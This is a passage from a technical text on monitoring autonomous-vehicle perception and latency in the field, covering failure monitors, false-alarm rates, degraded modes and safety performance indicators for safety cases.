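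A monitor does better if engineers train it on the detector's actual mistakes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) did this in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, using everyday photographs rather than driving data. Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with a description of the same image from a separate, general-purpose vision model. They trained it so that the two match when the detector has found everyone in the picture and differ when it has missed someone. Given one photograph of each kind, the monitor would correctly pick the one with a missed person 93 times in 100. Three out-of-distribution (OOD) scores would do so 53 or 54 times, compared with 50 for guessing.

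The new monitor's threshold was meant to reject 5% of the photographs in which the detector found everyone. In the photographs that remained, the detector found 84.5% of the people, up from 64.3% in the full set. In rain, snow and fog the gain was smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. The comparison with the OOD scores is somewhat biased towards the new monitor, because it was trained on labelled failures and they were not. The monitor also requires a second large network, and the paper did not measure the delay this would add.

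Results on recorded road data are much weaker. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitored a lidar detector on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed any road user up to 50 metres ahead and within 5.5 metres to either side, which happened in 15% of test frames. Their monitor summarises the detector's internal activity over four frames, covering 1.5 seconds. When set to catch 95% of the error frames, it also flagged 76% of the error-free frames. When set to catch half, it flagged 24%. Using four frames instead of one helped only a little, lowering the false-alarm rate at the 95% setting from 82% to 76%.

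The detector's confidence did worse than chance in that test. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so at least one object is likely to get a high score.

### Uncertainty from ensembles

Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnsemble*, describe how an object detector can turn disagreement within an ensemble into an estimate of uncertainty:

1. Five versions process the same image.
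2. Software groups boxes that overlap heavily and have the same class.
3. It averages the boxes in each group, giving confident ones more weight, and uses their spread as the uncertainty in position.
4. It multiplies the group's highest confidence by the share of versions that found the object.

If three of the five versions detect a cyclist and their highest confidence is 0.9, the final confidence is 3/5 × 0.9, or 0.54. The planner leaves more room when the boxes are widely spread.

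Ensembles take a lot of time and memory to run on a car. In this study, running five versions of the detector's final stage took 53.4 milliseconds instead of 10.7, and the model's size roughly doubled even though the versions shared an image encoder. Yang and colleagues' faster design gets five sets of detections from one model in 18.4 milliseconds. When they also switched off random parts of the network, the design scored higher than the full ensemble on a combined measure of detection and uncertainty, with 21.4 versus 19.3 on real street images and 19.1 versus 17.5 with simulated fog. The full ensemble's confidence scores were still better calibrated.

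Neither design helps with an object that every version misses, because then there are no boxes to disagree.

### Checking sensors, models and time against each other

Consistency checks look for outputs that cannot all be true. A car that is 30 metres away in one frame cannot be 45 metres away a tenth of a second later, and a lorry in the camera image should also return lidar points.

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, built a Function Monitor into a Volkswagen ID.3. It compares the objects that a camera model and a lidar model report, but only inside a "Safe Zone" computed from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. If the two models differ on an object's class, distance or dimensions by more than limits taken from a hazard analysis, the monitor raises a flag. A separate Anomaly Monitor checks camera images for scenes unlike the training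 data, using methods such as autoencoders.

The researchers staged two tests in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. In the first, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar model detected only a few scattered points and did not classify them. When the box came inside the Safe Zone, the vehicle made an emergency stop. In the second, a person lay on the ground. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, and the vehicle stopped and saved the recording. After the researchers retrained the model on that recording, it recognised the person and the monitor raised no flag.

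These tests show that the parts work together on a real car, but they didn't measure a detection rate or false-alarm rate, or compare the monitor with another one. The second pass used the same kind of scene that the model had just learned, so it doesn't show that the model would recognise someone else lying on another road. Learning the scene also removed the alarm that had stopped the car, so the planner now has to stop for the person, and the test didn't examine whether it would.

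The design calls for a majority vote among several perception models, but the test car had only two, so there was no majority when they disagreed. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same point about camera and radar, and suggests using earlier frames to break the tie. Software predicts the current scene from those frames and the car's own movement, then checks which sensor's reading is further from the prediction. Suppose a stationary pedestrian was 20 metres away and the car has moved one metre closer. If the radar now gives 19.1 metres and the camera 24, the camera is probably wrong. The method is less useful when something really has changed, because a correct reading of a child running out from behind a van also differs from the prediction.

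### Predicting a collision

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates the probability of a collision within three seconds. It uses the messages passed between a driving system's modules over the latest five frames, a quarter of a second of driving. These messages contain the detected objects, predicted movements, planned path and control commands. Because the monitor uses the planner's output as well as perception data, it can react to a planning fault that no perception monitor would detect. A late message can also cause a collision, but detecting the delay requires a separate timing check.

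All the results come from running Baidu's Apollo driving system in the CARLA simulator. The two scenarios were a motorway with vehicles cutting in and a junction without protected turns. Cheng and colleagues compared the monitor with time to collision (distance divided by closing speed), a set of safe-distance rules, and an autoencoder that read the same messages as the monitor. They set each threshold to give false alarms on 5% of safe frames in separate validation data.

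In the cut-in scenario, the monitor detected 48.9% of the frames that preceded a collision, compared with 11.1% for the best alternative. At the junction, the figures were 64.8% and 35.0%. With a stricter target of 1% false alarms, the monitor detected only about a quarter of these frames in either scenario. Each check took 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision in the cut-in scenario and 2.8 seconds before it at the junction. The cut-in figure needs some caution because the researchers labelled frames as dangerous only in the last three seconds, so more than half of the warnings in that scenario came while the frames still counted as safe. Some of these may have detected real danger early, and others may have been false alarms that happened to precede a crash.

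### 1,800 false alarms an hour

Even a very good monitor raises mostly false alarms if anomalies are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of anomalous frames and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal ones. At ten frames a second, the car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the monitor raises about 1,800 false alarms, or one every two seconds.

If one frame in 100,000 is anomalous, Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

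(0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.00019

With the false-alarm rate at one normal frame in 20, about one alarm in 5,300 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about one normal frame in 105,000.

Published tests hide this problem because they contain far more failures than ordinary driving does. The table applies each monitor's measured rates to an event that occurs in one frame in 100,000. For *EvoEye*, it uses the false-alarm rates on the test data, which differ slightly from the 5% target.

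| Monitor | Data | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Real alarms in the test | Real alarms at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TRIM* | Recorded road drives | 95% | 76% | 18% | 0.001% |
| *EvoEye*, cut-in | Simulation | 49% | 7% | 22% | 0.007% |
| *EvoEye*, junction | Simulation | 65% | 5% | 71% | 0.014% |
| Three landing monitors | Synthetic images | 48% | 39% | 24% | 0.001% |

The rate of one frame in 100,000 applies only to missed objects that call for action. Missed objects overall are much more common, as the 15% in *TRIM* shows, but most are harmless, and a car that braked for every one could hardly drive.

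### Persistence and the planned path

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur with probability 0.05³, and the rate would fall from 1,800 an hour to 4.5. Waiting for the third alarm adds two frames, or 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 2.7 metres.

But false alarms are correlated from frame to frame. An odd billboard, for example, stays in view for seconds and looks odd in every frame. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The 1,800 alarms then form about 180 episodes averaging ten frames, and 81% of them last at least three frames. Requiring three alarms in a row therefore still leaves about 146 false episodes an hour.

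Cheng and colleagues' results show the same weakness. They counted a drive as flagged after either one alarm frame or three in a row, and their published rates imply these counts:

| Scenario and false-alarm target | Frames required | Collision drives flagged | Safe drives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in, 5% | 1 | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Cut-in, 5% | 3 | 25 of 25 | 39 of 50 |
| Cut-in, 1% | 1 | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
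| Cut-in, 1% | 3 | 16 of 25 | 19 of 50 |
| Junction, 5% | 1 | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Junction, 5% | 3 | 91 of 99 | 18 of 33 |
| Junction, 1% | 1 | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |
| Junction, 1% | 3 | 55 of 99 | 2 of 33 |

In the cut-in scenario at the 5% target, 42 safe drives had a false alarm, and waiting for three frames before raising an alarm prevented it in only three of them. The simulator runs at 20 frames a second, so three frames last only 0.15 seconds. The drives were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer alarms.

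Restricting alarms to the planned path can reduce false alarms more. If only 2% of the false episodes concern something in or near the path, the number falls from 146 an hour to about three. The monitor must then locate the anomaly, which is impossible with only a single score for the whole image. The restriction also doesn't make misses easier to detect. *TRIM* considered only a corridor ahead of the car and still had a false-alarm rate of 76%.

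The watched area has to be wider than the car's lane. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 4.2 metres in three seconds, so a person well outside the lane now may be in front of the car when it arrives. The area should also move when the planner changes the car's path.

### What the car does after an alarm

A vehicle's response to an alarm should depend on how likely the alarm is to be real and how much harm the response could do. If one alarm in 5,300 is real, an automatic stop is worthwhile only if the accident it prevents is more than about 5,300 times as bad as a needless stop. For most single-frame alarms, the vehicle should therefore only log the event.

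The car can respond to a more credible alarm by slowing down, which causes little disruption. In the earlier safety-case example, the car needed about 22 metres to stop from 30 mph. From 20 mph, with a half-second reaction time and the same braking, it would need about 11 metres. The lower speed also allows more time to check the alarm against further sensor readings.

The car can also switch to another perception channel, such as the fallback in the *Connected Dependability Cage*, which uses no machine learning. The fallback clusters nearby lidar points and fits a simple shape to each cluster, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. It can work in scenes unlike any training data, but lidar shapes do not show the colour of a traffic light, so it suits a short drive to a safe stopping place better than a normal trip. Aslam and colleagues have not yet tested the automatic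 switch.

Remote assistance suits problems that can wait. In Aslam and colleagues' design, a person at a control centre can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to it, though the European Commission's rules would not allow the remote driving. If an answer takes ten seconds, a car at 30 mph travels 134 metres before receiving it, so the car should slow down or stop before requesting help. Staffing also limits how often cars can request help. With three requests per car per hour and one minute per request, a fleet of 1,000 cars would keep 50 people busy at all times. Some of their answers would also be wrong.

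Stopping is the strongest response, but it can cause a crash. If the car brakes hard from 30 mph with another vehicle following one second behind, and that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the two collide. Braking gently would avoid this, but the car would not stop in time for a person lying just ahead. A stopped car can also block a junction, a level crossing or an ambulance. Repeated needless stops might lead the operator to raise the alarm threshold so far that the monitor misses real dangers.

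A rule that combines several checks can make a vehicle brake hardest only when the evidence of an anomaly is clearest. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes such a rule for an autonomous racing car, which compares each sensor reading with its expected value. A large error in the satellite position alone puts the car into a degraded mode, while large errors in both the satellite and lidar positions trigger an emergency stop. A critical error in one other sensor is enough to stop the car. A road vehicle would need different limits, and its rule should account for the traffic behind it.

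### From alarm to training data

The car should make a recording at every alarm, even if it takes no other action, and store the monitor's score and the outputs of all the models with the recording. If 50 passing cars record the same billboard, software can merge their recordings into one case, as with repeated drift alarms.

A person reviews each case and answers the three questions separately. If the output was wrong, the case becomes a candidate for labelling and retraining. If the input was unusual but the output was right, the operator can add it to the monitor's examples of normal driving so that it does not raise the same false alarm again. If perception was right but the situation was dangerous, the recording should go to the engineers responsible for prediction or planning, because more labelled images would not help.

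The most valuable cases are often those that the current software handles worst. Cheng and colleagues applied this idea to their own monitor in simulation. For each drive, they measured the average gap between the predicted risk and what happened. They then varied drives where that gap was large or uneven, changing details such as speeds and starting positions, and retrained the monitor after every 20 new drives. After six hours, at the 5% target, the monitor caught 56.4% of the dangerous frames in the cut-in scenario, up from 48.9%, and 75.0% at the junction, up from 64.8%. Six hours of randomly chosen drives raised the junction figure to only 69.5% and lowered the cut-in figure to 42.6%.

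Engineers can rebuild a real near miss in a simulator and vary it, for example by making the other car go slightly faster, which a fleet cannot do on the road. The simulator also records every collision automatically, whereas engineers have to label real recordings.

The team should keep some of the logged cases out of training. If the fleet has recorded 40 people lying or sitting in the road, the team might train on 30 and test on the other ten, chosen from different places and days than the training cases. It should also rerun the old tests, since a model that has learned to detect people on the ground may start to mistake shadows and bin bags for people. Before the new version controls a car, the team has to refit any monitor that relies on the model's internal features and set its threshold again.

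## Monitoring latency and missed deadlines

A correct detection can be out of date by the time the vehicle uses it. Suppose a perception model exactly locates a 4.5-metre-long car crossing at 10 metres a second, but its output arrives 200 milliseconds after the camera recorded the image. By then the car has moved two metres, and the reported box and the real car share only 38% of the area they cover together. Many benchmarks require at least 50% to count a detection as correct, so comparing the output with the car's position at that moment would give one missed car and one false alarm.

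### From exposure to brake pressure

End-to-end latency is the time from a sensor measurement to the vehicle action that depends on it. It has six main parts, shown here with invented times.

| Part | What happens | Where the timestamp goes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The camera collects light | Start the count at the middle of the exposure | 10 ms |
| Transfer | The image moves to the computer | When the last of the image arrives | 20 ms |
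| Inference | The model turns the image into detections | When the detections are ready | 70 ms |
| Tracking | Software links them to earlier detections | When the list of tracks is ready | 10 ms |
| Planning | The planner chooses a path | When it sends the path | 60 ms |
| Actuation | The brakes build up pressure | When the car starts to slow | 130 ms |

The total latency is 300 milliseconds. Software that starts timing when the image reaches the computer and stops when the planner finishes would record only 140 milliseconds.

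Real measurements have similar gaps. In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) timed Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a full-scale vehicle. The sensor software timestamped each message just before sending it, not when the sensor captured the data, and the measurements left out actuation. Even so, the average latency was 522 milliseconds, and moving messages between programs took about 369 of those. He and Shi estimate that a faster message system would cut the average to 290 milliseconds, but they installed it on the vehicle only in the module that works out the car's position.

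Data also waits between stages. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes an Autoware configuration in which perception runs on a 100-millisecond timer. Data that arrives just after the timer fires waits almost 100 milliseconds, and the average wait is 50 milliseconds. Adding up the stages' running times would miss this delay.

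### When the clocks disagree

If the camera's clock is 30 milliseconds ahead of the computer's, every image seems newer than it is, and the measured latency is 30 milliseconds too short. Clocks also drift, and two whose rates differ by 20 parts per million separate by 72 milliseconds in an hour. A negative latency, or one that changes steadily and then jumps back, usually indicates a clock fault.

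Clock errors also put objects in the wrong place. According to *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset recorded from two vehicles, sensors in earlier datasets of this kind typically record more than 20 milliseconds apart. At a relative speed of 72 km/h, a 20-millisecond gap shifts an object by 40 centimetres. The *CATS-V2V* vehicles used GPS time to keep all their sensors within a millisecond of each other. *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) recommends adding the timestamp as close as possible to the measurement, before later stages add delays.

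An operator can also check the sensors' clocks while the car drives. *Self-Assessment and Correction of Sensor Synchronization* (2024) compares the rotation that two sensors measure. If both record the same turn but one records it 20 milliseconds later, their clocks differ by that amount. In a turn of 30 degrees a second, this error shifts the image by 0.6 degrees, which can look like a loose camera. The shift nearly disappears when the car drives straight, whereas a loose camera stays misaligned.

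### What averages hide

At 30 metres a second (67 mph), a vehicle travels another 9 metres before braking starts if there is an extra delay of 300 milliseconds. Average latency can hide such delays. If 99% of frames take 100 milliseconds and 1% take 600, the average is 105 milliseconds, but at ten frames a second a slow frame occurs about every ten seconds.

Operators therefore track high percentiles such as the 99th, the latency that 99% of frames do not exceed. He and Shi give 789 milliseconds for the 95th percentile, 1,037 for the 99th and 1,418 for the maximum. However, each is the sum of the values for four stages, which is correct only if all the stages are slow in the same frames. The paper's standard deviation of 123 milliseconds is also a sum, and it would be about 64 if the stages varied independently. The true values are probably between these sums and what independent stages would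 give, because a crowded street slows several stages at once. To measure them, the software has to carry each frame's capture time through to the brake command and calculate percentiles from the totals. Averaging the percentiles of different cars is also wrong, so each car should upload a histogram that the operator can add to the others.

The next figure to track is the number of missed deadlines, where a deadline is a latency limit set in advance. A car that processes ten frames a second and meets its deadline in 99.99% of them still misses it 3.6 times an hour. A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, misses 36,000 deadlines a day.

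Most single misses are harmless, but several in a row can leave the car without new information for a large part of a second. At 3.6 misses an hour, three in a row would occur about once in 28 million hours if misses were independent. If each miss instead has a 50% chance of being followed by another, a run of three or more would occur about every 2.2 hours. The operator should count runs by length as well as single misses.

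A latency log can also leave out the worst frames. In He and Shi's tests on a small computer, a widely used message system lost 2% of camera messages. A lost frame has no latency in the log, so losing the slowest frames would make every percentile look better. Numbering the frames shows which ones are missing.

Even a complete latency log understates how old the car's information is, because the car uses each output until the next one arrives. If the latency is L and a new output arrives every T seconds, the data in use is between L and L + T seconds old. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this on a full-scale test vehicle driven by a large model called DriveVA. Inference took 1.03 seconds, and the time from camera image to finished plan was 1.50 seconds. The image behind the plan in use had a median age of 2.26 seconds. With a new plan every 1.5 seconds,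 the formula gives almost the same figure, an average age of 1.5 + 0.75, or 2.25 seconds.

For safety, the most useful figure is the age of the data when the car starts to brake hard. A daily average includes hours of driving on quiet roads, but hard braking tends to happen in busy traffic, when the software is often at its slowest.

### Causes that appear in service

Inference times measured in the laboratory may not hold on the road. Huang and colleagues ran five models with the same inputs on the same type of processor, in the laboratory and on the vehicle. Inference times differed by more than 10% for three of the models. When the vehicle's usual software was also running, three of the five exceeded the deadline.

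Crowded scenes are one cause. *COLA* (2023) found a strong correlation between traffic density and end-to-end latency in Baidu's Apollo driving system. In a field study, *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that perception took longer when obstacles were closer together and nearer to the car. Yano and Azumi suggest separating this predictable work from the remaining variation. An operator could fit a line to normal driving:

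expected latency = a + b × number of objects

With a = 80 milliseconds and b = 0.5, a scene with 40 objects should take 100 milliseconds and one with 200 objects should take 180. If a scene with 40 objects takes 150 milliseconds, crowding does not explain the extra 50, and other records can help find the cause.

| Cause | Signature in telemetry | What helps to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded scene | Latency rises with the number of objects and falls when the street clears | Replaying the recording reproduces the delay |
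| Heat throttling (the chip slows down to cool) | Temperature is high, clock speed falls and every stage on the chip slows for minutes, even on empty roads | It occurs on hot days or in one car with poor cooling |
| Competing process | Latency rises in short bursts, and stages spend longer waiting for the processor or memory | The bursts coincide with another program, such as a data upload |
| Larger model after an update | Latency rises in a single step, and even the fastest frames take longer | Cars with the old version are unaffected |
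| Network delay in remote assistance | Messages to and from the assistant take longer, while latency on the car stays normal | The delays cluster by place, time or mobile carrier |

Design can reduce some of these problems. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a computer designed for predictable timing and low latency, and Just Auto reports that the computer connects to the vehicle's liquid cooling system. Competing processes are harder to avoid when programs share a chip. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) tested driving and cockpit software together. Under one scheduling method, the 99th-percentile latency of the driving tasks fell from 130 to 30 milliseconds as the chip gained more processing units.

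Monitoring can itself compete with the driving software for computing resources. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that logging all the data in a driving system may disturb its timing. A car can instead keep latency histograms continuously and save detailed timings only around missed deadlines.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers remote-assistance delays at seven US companies. Waymo reported a one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those overseas. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no established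 limit for remote assistance, in which the car still drives itself.

Even 250 milliseconds each way is short compared with the time an assistant usually needs to understand the scene, so the greater risk is that the situation changes before the answer arrives. The car should store the capture time of the images it sends and reject an answer that comes too late. It also needs a safe response when no answer comes. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told the senator that its truck would then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

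### Scoring a detector against the present

An ordinary benchmark waits for the detector to finish and compares its output with the image it processed, so a slow detector loses nothing. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, introduced a test that takes the delay into account. At each time tᵢ, it compares the true state of the street, yᵢ, with the latest output that was ready before tᵢ:

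streaming error = L({yᵢ, ŷ(tᵢ)}), for all times tᵢ

Here ŷ(tᵢ) is that latest output and L is any standard measure of error. On city video at 30 frames a second, average precision fell from 38.0 in the ordinary test to 6.2 in the streaming one. Better scheduling, combined with tracking objects and predicting their movement, raised it to 17.8. A simulation with unlimited processors reached only 20.3, because extra processors can handle more frames at once but do not shorten the time each frame takes.

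Li and colleagues also found that a detector can sometimes reduce latency by waiting. Suppose a detector takes 60 milliseconds to process each frame, and a new frame arrives every 33.3 milliseconds. If the detector always starts immediately on the latest frame, that frame is often already old, and the data in use is 103 milliseconds old on average. If it waits for a new frame each time, the average falls to 93 milliseconds.

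Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, applied streaming evaluation to 3D object detectors. One detector had a mean average precision of 39.1 on a desktop graphics card at 26 frames a second, but 29.9 on a small onboard computer at two frames a second. On the small computer, the researchers' own detector scored 30.4 when reusing the last output, 33.1 when moving each object forward at its estimated speed, and 35.3 with a learned prediction. A version accelerated to 3.4 frames a second scored 33.4, so moving objects forward at their estimated speed improved the score almost as much as the faster software did.

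A fleet operator can calculate a streaming score from uploaded clips, using labels from an offline model and the car's recorded output times. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between scores based on automatic labels and scores based on human ones, so automatic labels are good for comparing versions, though the absolute scores differ. The operator can also rescore the same clips with latencies recorded on a hot day to measure how much accuracy drops in the heat.

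### How much delay a car can tolerate

In driving tests, *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that models completed more than 91% of routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, but at most 8.4% with 200 milliseconds. Collision rates at 200 milliseconds were 83% to 100%.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, a fast model called LTF completed every trip on a 143-metre route with an extra second of delay, but the safety driver took over on both trips with two extra seconds. The car was limited to 4 metres a second (9 mph), so the tests provide little evidence about motorway driving. An operator has to find out how much delay is safe for its own cars and speeds by adding delay in simulation and on a closed track.

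The limit also depends on what the car does with late data. In simulation, Huang and colleagues repeated the last control command whenever a plan missed a 500-millisecond deadline, and one model collided on 80% to 90% of routes. When they froze the camera image for up to one or three seconds at a time but kept updating the car's speed and position, collision rates stayed near normal. A car with a late plan should therefore keep following the previous path, using its current position to correct the steering. This works only briefly, because a frozen image cannot show a pedestrian who has just stepped out.

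### Watchdogs and degraded modes

A watchdog is a timer that triggers a response unless a program resets it in time. It should run on separate hardware so that it keeps working if the main computer crashes. In He and Shi's message system, each program similarly compares the newest timestamp with a deadline for that sensor. This check catches a camera that has stopped sending, but it would miss a faulty driver program that keeps sending the same image with new timestamps. Comparing a few pixels between frames would expose that fault.

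Yano and Azumi point out that detecting a miss after the deadline leaves too little time for a safe response. Suppose the deadline is 300 milliseconds and the stages after perception need at least 90. If perception has not finished after 210 milliseconds, a miss is certain and the fallback can start at once. Checking at 180 milliseconds would leave more time for the fallback but would also interrupt some frames that were about to finish.

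The car's response can become stronger as it keeps missing deadlines. After one missed deadline, it follows its previous path. After several in a row, it enters a degraded mode, slowing down and doing less computing. If the misses persist, it makes a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop. Yano and Azumi describe an Autoware configuration in which the software for this manoeuvre runs on both the main computer and a second one.

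A small reduction in speed can offset a long delay. With braking of 6 metres per second squared and a latency of 0.2 seconds, a car travelling at 30 metres per second stops in 81 metres. If latency rises to 0.5 seconds, the car needs 90 metres, but slowing to 28.3 metres per second brings the distance back to 81 metres. Slowing down helps less with crossing traffic, which keeps moving at its own speed during the delay.

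To save computing time, the car can lower the image resolution or process images from fewer cameras. Huang and colleagues found that narrowing the view changed the planned paths 2.2 to 5.7 times as much as lowering the resolution to the same number of pixels. When they blacked out LTF's two side cameras, the car left its lane on both trips. Lowering the resolution is therefore usually the better choice, but their comparison measured changes in the path, not missed pedestrians, who may be only a few pixels tall at a distance.

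Choosing a permanent model involves the same trade-off between accuracy and speed. Suppose a larger model detects pedestrians at 60 metres instead of 50 but takes 300 milliseconds longer. At 15 metres a second, the car travels 4.5 metres during the extra delay, which is less than the 10 metres of warning it gains. At 30 metres a second it travels 9 metres. Above about 33 metres a second, the larger model leaves less room to stop than the smaller one, so an update that improves safety in a city could reduce it on a motorway.

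In Huang and colleagues' road tests, the two models with the highest benchmark scores, DriveVA and ReCogDrive, missed the 1.2-second deadline, and neither completed any of its five trips. LTF scored seven points lower than DriveVA on a 100-point scale but completed all five of its trips. Latency probably doesn't explain both failures, though, because ReCogDrive missed the deadline by only 4 milliseconds.

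## Linking field data to the claims in a safety case

A measurement counts as evidence for a safety case only if someone has stated in advance which claim it tests and what result would contradict that claim. Otherwise, a fleet operator can measure late outputs, missed pedestrians and hard braking for years and not learn whether its safety case still holds. The table shows this for the pedestrian claim from the earlier safety-case example, using invented figures.

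| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car stops for pedestrians in its path at speeds up to 30 mph |
| Assumption | The perception model detects them before the car is too close to stop |
| Indicator | Late detections per 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian in or entering the path |
| Threshold | 2 |
| Observation window | Four weeks, with 50,000 audited encounters |
| Action after a breach | A safety engineer decides within a day whether to restrict the fleet, and starts an investigation |

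### What makes a measure a safety performance indicator

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, defines the term "safety performance indicator" (SPI). According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), the definition has three parts: a measured quantity supported by evidence, a threshold, and a safety-case claim that depends on how the quantity compares with the threshold.

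An ordinary performance measure lacks a threshold, a link to a claim in the safety case, or both. Mean average precision on last month's clips may help a team compare two detectors, but no claim becomes false if the figure falls from 71 to 70. The 99th-percentile latency is also an ordinary measure until the safety case claims that the car reacts within half a second and the operator derives a latency limit from that claim.

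British researchers use the term "safety performance indicator" (SPI) more loosely. Perren and colleagues call a collision a "lagging measure" and treat the number of collisions per million miles as an SPI, whether or not it is used to test a particular claim. A company that reports SPIs to a regulator should therefore state which definition it uses.

Under the UL 4600 definition, a breach means that the claim is false, but the absence of a breach does not prove it true. The indicator in the table counts only pedestrians whom a labeller could plainly see while the car still had room to stop. It leaves out a child who steps out from behind a van ten metres ahead, so the car could hit several such children without a breach. That hazard needs its own indicator and its own claim, for example that the car slows down beside parked vehicles.

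Lagging indicators count harm, such as injuries per million miles. Leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as late detections or unexpected emergency stops. According to Ratiu and colleagues, a safety case cannot rely on lagging indicators alone under UL 4600. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a week and late detections injure someone about once a year. If that rate doubled, there would be only one more injury a year, which could easily be chance. The same fleet might meet 100,000 pedestrians in or entering its path every week, so a doubling of late detections would show up much sooner.

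An indicator can be lagging for one claim and leading for another. For example, a late detection directly contradicts the claim that the model detects people in time, but it is only an early warning for the claim that the car does not injure them.

### From a risk budget to a threshold

A risk budget is the amount of harm that a safety case accepts, divided among the possible causes. Suppose the budget is 10 pedestrian injuries per 100 million miles, and the engineers allot two of them to late detection. The other eight cover prediction, planning, braking and everything else. The threshold follows from this formula:

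threshold = injuries allowed per mile / (encounters per mile × chance of injury per late detection)

If a car meets a pedestrian in or entering its path once every 10 miles, and one late detection in 1,000 leads to an injury, the threshold is 0.00000002 / (0.1 × 0.001), or 2 late detections per 10,000 encounters.

The operator also has to monitor both numbers in the denominator. If it expands into a city centre where its cars meet twice as many pedestrians per mile, the threshold falls to 1 per 10,000, although the model is the same.

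"Late" also needs an exact definition. Here a detection is late if the pedestrian is closer than the car's stopping distance when the model first reports them:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

In this formula, v is the car's speed, t is its reaction time and a is its deceleration. At 30 mph on a dry road, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 5.9 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 22 metres. On a wet road, where the deceleration might be only 4.5 metres per second squared, it is 27 metres. Software that used the dry-road deceleration in the rain would wrongly count a detection at 24 metres as on time.

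At the threshold rate, an audit of 50,000 random encounters would find 10 late detections on average. Four or fewer would be good evidence that the true rate is below the threshold, 16 or more would be good evidence that it is above, and anything in between would be inconclusive. A cautious operator treats 11 or more as a breach, because the safety case has to show that the car is safe. If the true rate were 1 per 10,000, this rule would produce a false alarm in about 1% of windows.

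Suppose the count is usually four or five per window, but one window has 17, or 3.4 per 10,000 encounters. Twelve of the 17 happened in rain after dark, which made up only 4,000 of the encounters, so the rate was 30 per 10,000 on rainy nights and about 1 per 10,000 the rest of the time. The safety case relied on tests by day, by night and in rain, but nobody had tested rain at night. Its argument rested on an unstated assumption that good results in each condition would carry over to both together.

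The engineer limits the cars to 20 mph in rain after dark, which cuts the wet stopping distance from 27 metres to 13. If the model first detected nine of those 12 people at between 13 and 27 metres, it would have detected them in time at the lower speed. The other eight late detections would give a rate of 1.6 per 10,000. That rate is below the threshold, but a count of eight is too high to be good evidence that the true rate is also below it. The speed limit is therefore a temporary measure while the company decides whether to patch the model.

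The engineers then revise the argument:

| | Before the breach | After the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The car stops for pedestrians in its path at up to 30 mph | The limit is 20 mph in rain after dark |
| Assumption | Good results at night and in rain carry over to rainy nights | Rainy nights are a separate condition |
| Evidence | Tests by day, by night and in rain | The same, plus track tests and labelled clips from rainy nights |
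| Indicator | One rate for all encounters | The same, plus a rate for rainy nights over a longer window |

The new indicator needs a longer window because 4,000 encounters at the threshold rate would produce less than one late detection on average. The engineers should also look for the same mistake elsewhere in the safety case, for example in how it treats low sun on wet roads.

### An argument for the indicators themselves

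Relying on SPIs involves a further claim, that the indicators will expose a failing safety case early enough for someone to act. Ratiu and colleagues, who work at two Volkswagen companies and two German universities, wrote out the argument behind that claim. It has three branches:

- **Definition.** Lagging SPIs cover every kind of loss and near miss by the whole vehicle. Leading SPIs predict losses early enough to prevent them. Together they cover the important parts of the safety case, and engineers update them when the system or its surroundings change.
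- **Collection and analysis.** The vehicles reliably record and send breaches, and staff find the root cause of each one in time.
- **Response.** The company revises the safety case and its indicators, changes how the fleet operates, or changes the system, including its training data. How fast it must respond depends on the size of the fleet and the increase in risk.

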